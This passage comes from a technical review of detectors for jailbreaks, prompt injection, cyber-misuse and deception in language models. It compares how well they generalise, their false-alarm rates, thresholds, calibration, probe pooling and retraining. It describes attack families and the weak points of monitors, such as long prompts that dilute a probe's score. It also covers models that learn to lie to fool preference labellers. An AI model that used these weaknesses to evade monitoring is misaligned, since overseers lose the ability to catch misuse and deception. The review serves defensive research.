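| Adaptive | 70.9 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 92.4 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 95.8 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| PAIR | 5.3 | 13.3 | 82.7 | 70.7 |
| PAP | 36.0 | 44.0 | 84.0 | 68.0 |

When trained only on AutoDAN attacks, the detector caught 98.5% of them and at most 3% of any other type of attack. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the detector needs training examples from the same family as an attack, though not of the exact attack.

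Their figures also allow a rough check on whether training on a second attack improves detection of a third. Adding PAIR to GCG raised detection of Adaptive from 70.9% to 92.4%, but adding AutoDAN instead lowered it to 63.3%. Adding GCG to PAIR lowered detection of PAP from 84.0% to 68.0%. Detection fell in two of these three cases even though each added attack also brought up to 200 more examples. The comparison leaves out false positive rates, so some of these changes may only mean that the detector became stricter or more lenient overall.

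The number of training examples mattered much less than whether they included the attack family being tested. When training and testing used the same attacks, raising the number of examples of each attack from 1 to 200 increased detection from 76.3% to 93.7% on Vicuna and from 96.6% to 99.8% on Llama 2. But training on 200 examples of GCG did not help the detector recognize AutoDAN, a family missing from its training data.

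### A detector trained without attacks

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, by contrast, used no jailbreaks in training. They studied three models that accept both images and text, and trained on harmless questions and plainly harmful requests, each with a matching image. On six unseen attacks, which hid harmful requests in places such as flowcharts and altered images, the average AUROC was 0.982, 0.984 and 0.971 for the three models.

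The detector first uses a linear classifier at each layer of the model to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on only 100 pairs of harmless and harmful inputs, and kept the layers where accuracy on separate data was at least 90%. The probabilities form a short list, S, with one number per retained layer instead of several thousand.

The second step looks for unusual lists. A small network called an autoencoder learns to compress S and then rebuild it, using 320 harmless inputs. If Ŝ is the rebuilt list, the detector's score is the squared error

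δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖².

The autoencoder's error is small for lists like those of harmless inputs and larger for lists with a different pattern. It learns only what harmless inputs look like, so it can't overfit to a particular attack.

Both steps contributed to the result. When Liang and colleagues fed the autoencoder raw activations instead of per-layer probabilities, performance dropped sharply. When they kept the probabilities but replaced the autoencoder with a simple threshold for each layer, the average AUROC fell to between 0.857 and 0.875. The choice of harmful requests made little difference: training on HarmBench instead of AdvBench gave average AUROCs of 0.984 to 0.985. Giving the autoencoder harmful requests as well as harmless inputs helped slightly on two models and hurt on the third.

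The most likely explanation is that all six attacks, like the training data, contain harmful requests, though the attacks disguise them. On average, the layer classifiers rated the disguised requests as less unsafe than plain ones but more unsafe than harmless inputs. The attacks changed the model's final behaviour but left traces of the request in its middle layers. Training on plain harmful requests therefore gave good coverage of these attacks once the detector had discarded most other information. Candogan and colleagues' detector instead relied on how an attack disturbs the model's first few words, which varies between attack families. Liang and colleagues' approach may not work for prompt injection, where the planted instruction can be an ordinary request that is harmful only because the wrong person made it.

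The average AUROC also overstates how useful the detector would be in practice. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught an average of 49%, 76% and 72% of attacks on the three models. On all three, it caught none of the attacks that have the model reconstruct a scrambled request from an image. The harmless and attacked test inputs also come from different datasets, the same weakness that made Fomin's cross-validation scores misleading. Liang and colleagues found that harmless exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics scored about as low as the other harmless inputs, so the detector doesn't simply flag anything unfamiliar. A stronger check would be to disguise harmless requests the same way as the attacks and see whether the detector flags them.

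### Training data from written rules

A developer can generate varied training data instead of pooling public datasets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started from a "constitution", a list of written rules defining which kinds of content are harmful and which are harmless. In the version for chemical weapons, for example, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining the chemistry of household products is not.

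A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Next, software translates or paraphrases these examples, changes the system prompt, applies known jailbreak techniques, or combines several of these methods. Separately, a language model generates new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Sharma and colleagues add large pools of harmless text and fine-tune one language model to screen prompts and another to screen replies.

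This method avoids part of the problem with pooled datasets. The same process generates and transforms both harmful and harmless examples, so a translated or paraphrased prompt can be either. However, the pools of harmless text still carry only one label, and the invented attacks are mostly harmful.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Claude with the classifiers blocked more than 95% of these attempts, while Claude alone blocked 14%. All the attempts aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject that the constitution covers thoroughly. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers can handle new techniques, but little evidence about how they handle new subjects.

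Sharma and colleagues also tested the amount and the variety of training data separately, which few studies of misuse detectors do. With the false positive rate held fixed, larger training sets substantially improved detection by their fine-tuned detectors, and using more transformations generally improved it too. They tested the transformations with a quarter of the training text, so the benefit of variety apparently didn't depend on a larger total. The transformations leave the underlying question unchanged, so this variety was only in how people ask.

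Sharma and colleagues warn that adding low-quality attack examples to the training data can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model. An attack that fails this check but is labelled "harmful" is a labelling error.

The classifier that screens replies did better on the unseen attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that only the prompts were new. A useful answer about a nerve agent contains much the same chemistry however an attacker disguises the question, so the replies still resembled the training data. Some of the new attacks also made Claude's answers worse and stranger, which probably made them easier to spot. A developer can therefore reduce the need for broad training data by monitoring the point where different attacks lead to the same result.

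Checking a reply without its prompt works only if the reply can be understood by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that got past the original pair of classifiers, in some cases because the reply made sense only alongside the prompt. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with its prompt, and used no special training data for the new task. Hired attackers then found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, down from 0.019.

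Cunningham and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using the same sort of rule-based data. The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the examples. Sharma and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers, by contrast, had kept improving with more data. This difference fits the pattern in the truthfulness and high-stakes experiments, where linear probes needed few examples once the training data covered the right kinds. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never been in the training data, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The training data may still have included the techniques these attackers used, so this is an easier test than leaving out a whole family of attack.

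Attackers can still defeat many detectors by adapting to them. Fomin cites work in which such attackers defeated twelve recent defences. Hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, against the final version of Anthropic's system, which combines the probe with a fine-tuned classifier. They found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues did not test how much of that resistance came from the varied training data and how much from the system's design.

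## Benign examples, false alarms and thresholds

A detector learns to separate two classes, so it needs varied harmless examples as well as varied harmful ones. Harmless tasks such as playing a villain, writing a thriller, explaining how phishing works or editing a configuration file look a little like deception or misuse. If the harmless training data is all ordinary chat, it contains no examples that teach the detector to tell these tasks from real deception or misuse.

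Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the two probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on false statements that weren't meant to deceive. For example, they had Llama-3.3-70B be sarcastic, play a game called "Wrong Answers Only" or recite an actor's line. Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of these replies as deceptive, but fewer than 36% of those in which the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the roleplay-trained probe flagged 96% of replies and the instruction-trained probe flagged 4%.

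Role-play can also cause false alarms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the original instruction-trained probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

Misuse detectors often raise false alarms because of vocabulary. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied language models trained to resist prompt injection, which can make the same mistake even though they are not separate detectors. One refused ordinary documentation on how to "ignore" whitespace in a code comparison or "override" a timeout setting. Specialist subjects also cause false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so missing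 training data is not the only cause.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a fraction π of exchanges is harmful, and the detector has detection rate d and false positive rate f, then

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones, and a detector with a 95% detection rate catches 95. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,999 harmless exchanges, so about 0.9% of its flags are correct. If the false positive rate rises to 5% on new traffic, it flags 49,995 harmless exchanges, and about 0.2% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

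Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did a similar calculation for two fine-tuned prompt injection detectors that scored very well on ordinary test data. If one input in a thousand were an attack, only 7.0% of one detector's flags and 3.8% of the other's would be correct.

A detector can deteriorate in this way with little change in its AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 and a 1% false positive rate, and then a new kind of harmless input comes to make up 5% of harmless traffic. If the detector scores all of these inputs above every attack, AUROC falls only to 0.94, but the false positive rate rises to almost 6%. If they instead score just above the threshold and below most attacks, the false positive rate rises just as much, but AUROC hardly changes.

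### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well thresholds carry over to real users' prompts. It tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of attack. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect detects signs of refusal in the model's activations. The other two were a linear probe and a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

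Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The table gives the percentage flagged when the same thresholds were applied to harmless prompts that real users wrote, taken from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
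| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

With only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the results are higher. Thresholds set on Dolly produced rates above 5% in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. Thresholds set on either collection of real users' prompts worked better on the other than the Dolly thresholds did.

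Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Some of its earlier detection rate had therefore come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, no detector that used the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even though the highest mean AUROC was 0.962.

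On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, a jailbreak that adds an optimised suffix to a harmful request, but caught only 0.2% of these attacks at the 5% setting. This is possible because attacks can score above most harmless prompts but still fall below the threshold. If every attack scored above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks. A small change in the threshold can then greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

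The researchers also changed the kinds of attack in MTK's reference set without changing its size. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with SAA-style ones raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts did not change detection of SAA. On Mistral, adding the SAA-style prompts lowered detection of both SAA and the other families. Adding a new kind of harmful example can therefore reduce detection of other attacks once the developer resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

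### Calibration and its limits

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies. *WOLF* (2025), which tests language models in the deception game Werewolf, gives the example that a suspicion of 0.6 should be right about 60% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting scores into bins and calculating the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |average score in bin b − share of positives in bin b|,

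where n_b is the number of examples in bin b and N is the total.

Calibration depends on how common attacks are. If half the test inputs are attacks, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an input is an attack. In traffic where only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim applied temperature scaling, which divides a detector's raw score z by a constant T before the sigmoid converts it to a probability. This roughly halved the calibration error of their two detectors. But z/T has the same sign as z, so no probability crossed 0.5, and with the threshold at 0.5 the detectors flagged the same harmless prompts as before.

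Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied thresholds and calibration in three released prompt-injection detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2) and in Qwen2.5-7B prompted to act as a detector. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept it fixed on other data. The table gives the percentage of harmless inputs flagged.

| Harmless inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Qwen2.5-7B |
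|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Emails and tables | 39.7 | 14.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Harmless prompts in a jailbreak dataset | 1.3 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 8.8 |
| Prompts with words typical of injections | 46.0 | 19.2 | 13.0 | 2.9 |

ProtectAI-v2 did best on the harmless prompts from the jailbreak dataset and worst on the other two new kinds, so a low false positive rate on one new kind is weak evidence of a low rate on another. The exact rates are uncertain because only about four prompts (1% of 399) determined each threshold.

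Newer detectors can do much better on benign prompts with suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the detector LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts in NotInject, the dataset Biswas used for this test. Another detector, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Some of the contrast with ProtectAI-v2 may come from Biswas's thresholds, which were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028 for the three released detectors.

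A fixed threshold can also be too strict. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.909 on attacks that hide instructions in documents to change a model's behaviour without mentioning anything harmful, but it missed 80.5% of them. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks and could still have kept false alarms within the 1% target.

Biswas also reports that the detectors give the attacks they miss an average probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless. Much of this follows from the thresholds. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.028 every missed attack is given a probability of more than 0.972 of being harmless.

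On documents with hidden scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 across all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so their large errors carried little weight in the overall figure. The attack-only figure measures how low the attacks score rather than how well the detector is calibrated. A detector that gave every input a score of 60/838, or 0.072, would be perfectly calibrated overall but would have an error of 0.928 on the attacks. The result still supports Biswas's practical warning that good overall calibration is no evidence that a detector catches attacks.

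### Lie detectors in preference learning

False alarms also matter when developers use detectors to train a model. In preference learning, a labeller chooses between two replies, a reward model learns from those choices, and the main model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the labeller believes plausible lies, the main model can learn to lie.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tested a way to limit this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which is separate from the study of 28 scenario families. A linear probe scores each reply. Replies above the threshold go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap labeller that is easily fooled. The researchers simulated both labellers, which preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the probe had missed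 the lie and 12% when the probe had flagged it.

The experiments used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. With the probe's threshold set to catch 99% of lies, the share of the trained model's replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The probes also tended to improve with model size. Probes trained on DolusChat itself and set to catch 90% of lies flagged less than 3% of honest replies on every model above 1 billion parameters.

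False alarms rose sharply when the probe's training data didn't match the data used to fine-tune the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a 90% detection rate, probes trained on the matching dataset, DolusChat, flagged 0.3% of honest Llama replies and 1.9% of honest Qwen replies. Probes trained on MASK, an honesty benchmark, flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. Probes trained on simple true and false facts flagged 14% for Llama. For every 100,000 honest replies, the expensive labeller would have to check 300 with the DolusChat probe for Llama, 14,000 with the Llama probe trained on facts, and at least 43,000 with the Qwen probe trained on MASK.

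At the highest detection rates, probes trained on replies written by people or other models flagged more than half of the honest replies written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training the probes on the model's own replies reduced these false alarms.

The final model had about as many undetected lies with the mismatched probes as with the matched ones, because the researchers had set the thresholds to reach a chosen detection rate on DolusChat. The mismatch therefore mostly caused more false alarms. A developer without labelled lies from the new data couldn't set the threshold this way, and might miss more lies too.

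One version of the method rejects every flagged reply, so it doesn't need the expensive labeller. FAR.AI warns that this version depends on a low false positive rate, but in the paper's test it performed no worse even when the probe flagged up to about half of honest replies. That test used pairs with one honest and one deceptive reply, so wrongly rejecting honest replies may do more harm in ordinary preference data.

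Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend diverse training data for the detector. Their experiments support matching the data to the task but don't test diversity, because they trained each probe on a single dataset. The datasets also differ in size, with 612 simple facts and 1,000 examples in MASK.

### New harmless kinds or more of the same

There is direct evidence that the kind of harmless data used to set thresholds matters more than the amount. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated their MTK test with samples of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly sample, and the resulting thresholds still produced fewer false alarms on real users' prompts than those set on Dolly. Results for phishing filters are similar. *CyberCane* (2026) kept the phishing emails the same and changed only the legitimate mail, and thresholds set on a broad collection of mail kept false alarms at or near the 1% target. A developer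 can easily collect suitable data from a service's own traffic, because if one in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain no harmful ones.

Shire and Kim come closest to testing the effect of adding more training data of the same kind. They trained detectors on about 27,000 prompts, nearly half of them harmless, and tested the detectors on two sets of harmless prompts about security and AI instructions: 600 written for the benchmark and 872 from public collections. Their best detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 48.1% of those written for the benchmark and 31.4% of those from public collections.

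They then added 419 harmless training examples similar to the written set. The false alarm rate on that set fell to 0.1%, but on the public set it stayed at 31.0%. A second detector, based on DistilBERT, fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written set and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public set. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 had no consistent effect on the public set's false alarm rate. Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem either. With an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection) of at least 0.95, DeBERTa's lowest average false alarm rate on the public set was 22.6%.

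Adding more harmless examples of one kind therefore did little to reduce false alarms on another. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections, but one comparison suggests that it would help. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS, which was absent from its training data. It flagged 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly, and its training data included reworded versions of other prompts from both. LMSYS prompts were still more likely to cause false alarms after Shire and Kim accounted for command-like wording such as "act as", but the collections may differ in other ways.

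Sharma and colleagues come closer to testing new kinds of harmless examples. In one experiment they removed the harmless examples generated from Anthropic's written rules and kept only a fixed pool of general harmless text. Including the generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%. They then removed one of three groups at a time: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, which count as harmless for a chemical-weapons classifier. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that screens replies. In preliminary tests, adding harmless categories that an earlier version had wrongly flagged also reduced false alarms.

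These results favour training on more kinds of harmless examples, but removing a group also removes its examples, so some of the drop in performance could come from having less data. None of these studies varies the number of harmless kinds while keeping the number of harmless training examples fixed. A clean test would also keep the attacks and the detection rate the same, and measure false alarms on harmless kinds that no detector had trained on.

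## Detector design, second checks and retraining

Developers can prepare for new kinds of attack without collecting more varied examples. They can change the detector's design, have a stronger model check doubtful cases, or retrain the detector as new attacks appear. Kramár and colleagues tried the first two while building misuse probes for Gemini, and concluded that a probe needs both good design and diverse training data to work broadly.

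### Cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. It contained no long prompts, published jailbreaks or automated red-team prompts, so testing on those showed how the probes handled new kinds of input. The researchers made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. For the red-team prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack in a story, and a separate check confirmed that the reply was still harmful.

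Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on the different datasets,

Σ wᵢ·eᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The stated weights for the paper's overall error are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. But the overall errors in the main results match the separate error rates only if misses have a weight of 2, so those totals count misses less than the stated weights imply.

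The table gives error rates in percent for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted detector.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
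| Maximum over tokens | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

### Finding a short passage in a long prompt

The first two probes missed most long attacks because of their pooling, the step that combines the scores of single tokens into one score for the prompt. Suppose L harmful tokens each score s₁ and the other T − L tokens each score s₀. Averaging gives

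s₀ + (L/T)·(s₁ − s₀).

If 50 harmful tokens in a million-token prompt score 4 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.9997, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the attack.

An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. If y_t is the activation at token t after a small neural network has processed it, and q and v are learned vectors, the pooled score is

A = Σ exp(q·y_t)·(v·y_t) / Σ exp(q·y_t).

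The exponential gives some tokens much more weight than others, but all the weights still have to share one total. If q·y_t is higher by a for harmful tokens than for the rest, their share of the weight is

L·eᵃ / (L·eᵃ + T − L).

With L = 50 and a = 5, that share is 89% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.7% in a prompt of a million, so the pooled score falls from 3.3 to about −2.0. Softmax pooling, in which a token's own score sets its weight, can fail in the same way.

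Taking the maximum avoids the problem, because max(v·y_t) is 4 however much harmless text surrounds the passage. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, combines the two ideas. It calculates the attention average A_t over each run of 10 tokens ending at token t, and its score for the whole prompt is

R = max over t of A_t.

Taking a maximum also has a weakness, because a longer harmless prompt gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would set off the detector 59% of the time. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring windows overlap, but the probe that took a maximum over single tokens did flag 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

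Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, cutting its misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it raised the training cost 22-fold, partly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe missed 3.0% after training only on short prompts, although the researchers chose its threshold and the best of 100 training runs using validation data that included long attacks.

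Pooling also affects false alarms on technical language. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, point out that maximum and softmax pooling let a few words determine the score, so a biologist's harmless question can set off the probe by naming a pathogen. An earlier probe had this fault even though its training data included plenty of harmless specialist text. Their design averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one alarming phrase is not enough to trigger the probe. Training also penalises uneven scores on harmless examples.

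One study measured performance with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. On chemical-weapons requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its probe scored 0.817, compared with 0.789 for Anthropic's softmax-weighted design and 0.701 for the rolling-window design. Reading activations from a different part of each layer raised the score by 0.12, more than the change in pooling did. The probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of specialist terms.

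### Attacks that better pooling did not catch

Better pooling helped much less with attacks that were hard for reasons other than length. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of red-team prompts, about as many as the ordinary attention probe did. It also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though it had trained on 41 examples of them, which may have been too few. Checkervarty's linear probes achieved much of their improvement with fewer examples, but an attention probe has more weights to fit.

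Kramár and colleagues' conclusion that diverse training data is also necessary is plausible, but no experiment in the paper or its appendices varies the number of kinds of data while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The closest experiment added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, which cut the miss rate from 43.4% to 35.5% on red-team prompts, a kind still absent from training, and from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks. But the probe also flagged twice as many ordinary short prompts (0.6%, up from 0.3%), so part of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The long prompts also increased the total number of examples along with the number of kinds.

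An appendix reports tests of the designs on academic datasets whose training and test examples come from the same source. The ordinary attention probe did as well as the new designs on these datasets, which suggests that the new designs help mainly with inputs unlike the training data.

Other design choices can reduce the need for labelled data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing, in which the model receives an instruction about what to look for before a probe reads its activations. This method takes more computation, but it needed less training data and worked well on new data. Yoo and Skapars found that restricting a probe to well-chosen components of the activations can also improve transfer from a single dataset, although finding the best components required labelled examples of the new kind of data.

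### Data sources and designs in one experiment

Unlike the earlier Gemini work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares training sets that have nearly equal numbers of passages but draw on different ranges of sources. The researchers trained probes on Beam, a Reflection AI model, using transcripts of AI agents at work. One training set had 325,469 labelled passages, all from a campaign of automated attacks. The other had 316,228 passages from that campaign, real deployments and outside vendors. The sets may also have differed in passage length and in their share of harmful examples.

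The researchers used a partial AUROC, which counts only false positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results on new conversations from deployments and vendors.

| Probe design | Trained on campaign only | Trained on mixed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (keeps a running memory of the conversation) | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Token by token | 0.647 | 0.774 |
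| Attention | 0.625 | 0.713 |

Even the weakest design trained on mixed sources did better than the strongest one trained on the campaign alone. The broader data lowered the recurrent probe's score on new campaign conversations by only 0.007. But the mixed training set contained the same sources as the test, so the result only shows how much it helps to train on the sources being tested. A probe trained on several sources might still fail on one it had never seen.

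Some kinds of variation within the campaign had little effect on probe performance. Probes trained on conversations with simulated software tools did almost as well on conversations where the tools really ran, and probes trained on direct requests generalized to adversarial ones.

Detection also kept improving as the training data grew to about a million labelled passages, and the recurrent probe gained more from the extra data than the token-by-token probe did. More precise labels also made a large difference. In a matched comparison, a recurrent probe trained with a label for each passage had a partial AUROC of 0.900 at finding harmful requests, while one trained with a single label per conversation had 0.641.

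### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade first uses a detector that needs little compute, then sends only some cases to one that needs more, as Anthropic's probe-first system does. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

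In Kramár and colleagues' version, the developer picks two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below t₀ and flags it if the score is above t₁. A prompted language model classifies the rest.

The researchers' best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix puts the share at 3%. At 8%, the main cost is roughly 8% of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone, 2.04% for Flash alone, and lower than either for the combination. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. The true gain over Flash may be small, because the researchers identified the best combination from the test results and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

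The second check can't help with an attack that the probe confidently accepts. If s is the probe's score and m is the language model's miss rate on the uncertain cases, the cascade's miss rate is

P(s < t₀) + P(t₀ ≤ s ≤ t₁)·m.

Suppose the probe scores 40% of a new kind of attack below t₀ and sends another 30% to the language model, which misses a fifth of those. The cascade then misses 40% + 6% = 46% of the attacks, and even a perfect language model would reduce this only to 40%. Lowering t₀ would send more attacks to the second stage, but also more harmless prompts. The probe still needs training data broad enough for new attacks to score at least t₀.

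A probe sometimes detects harmful content better than a language model does. Large prompted models can recognise some lies almost perfectly, but Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe found 93.1% of harmful passages in agent conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Both had thresholds intended to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, though the probe flagged more harmless passages (10.8%, compared with 7.2%). On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates. A language model is therefore most useful as a second check on inputs unlike the probe's training data, provided the probe passes them on.

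### Retraining as jailbreaks change

Developers can also broaden a detector's training data after launch. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on prompts from February to December 2023. The 19,650 harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came mainly from online forums, and the researchers simulated the other 3,000 by sampling from 76 jailbreaks on a sharing website according to users' votes. They added a harmful request to nearly all the jailbreaks. The dataset therefore represents ordinary use realistically but only approximates how attacks spread.

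The detector was a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After training on the first month alone, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers then retrained it every week. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels together with all the earlier data. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this raised the detection rate over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining with correct human labels.

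Self-labelling works only if the detector already recognises most of each week's attacks. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough for that, and the same 76 appeared repeatedly in the simulated data. Results were worse when the initial training set covered one week instead of a month. With the one-week set, at a 0.3% false positive rate, weekly self-labelling reached 97.3%, while human labels reached 99.8%. At the longest retraining interval tested, labelled "bimonthly", self-labelling reached 95.5%, no better than leaving the detector unchanged.

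Self-labelling may also work less well for activation probes than for fine-tuned detectors. When Piet and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a classifier on top of it, self-labelling lowered detection from 96.4% to 95.6% at a 1% false positive rate. Human labels raised detection to 99.9%, so the classifier could learn the new attacks, but its own labels were not reliable enough to train it.

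### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

For attacks unlike anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests whether a suspected jailbreak works with other harmful requests, rather than looking for familiar wording. It starts when a moderation tool flags a model's reply as harmful. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak, sends the resulting prompts to a small model, and counts the types of harm in the replies. If it finds at least five, it classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

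The researchers tested both monitors on two automated attacks absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. Among attacks that produced harmful replies, the behavioural monitor caught 79% of GCG and 51% of AutoDAN, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%. On the main dataset, the behavioural monitor did worse than the retrained detector. At a 1% false positive rate, the behavioural monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts.

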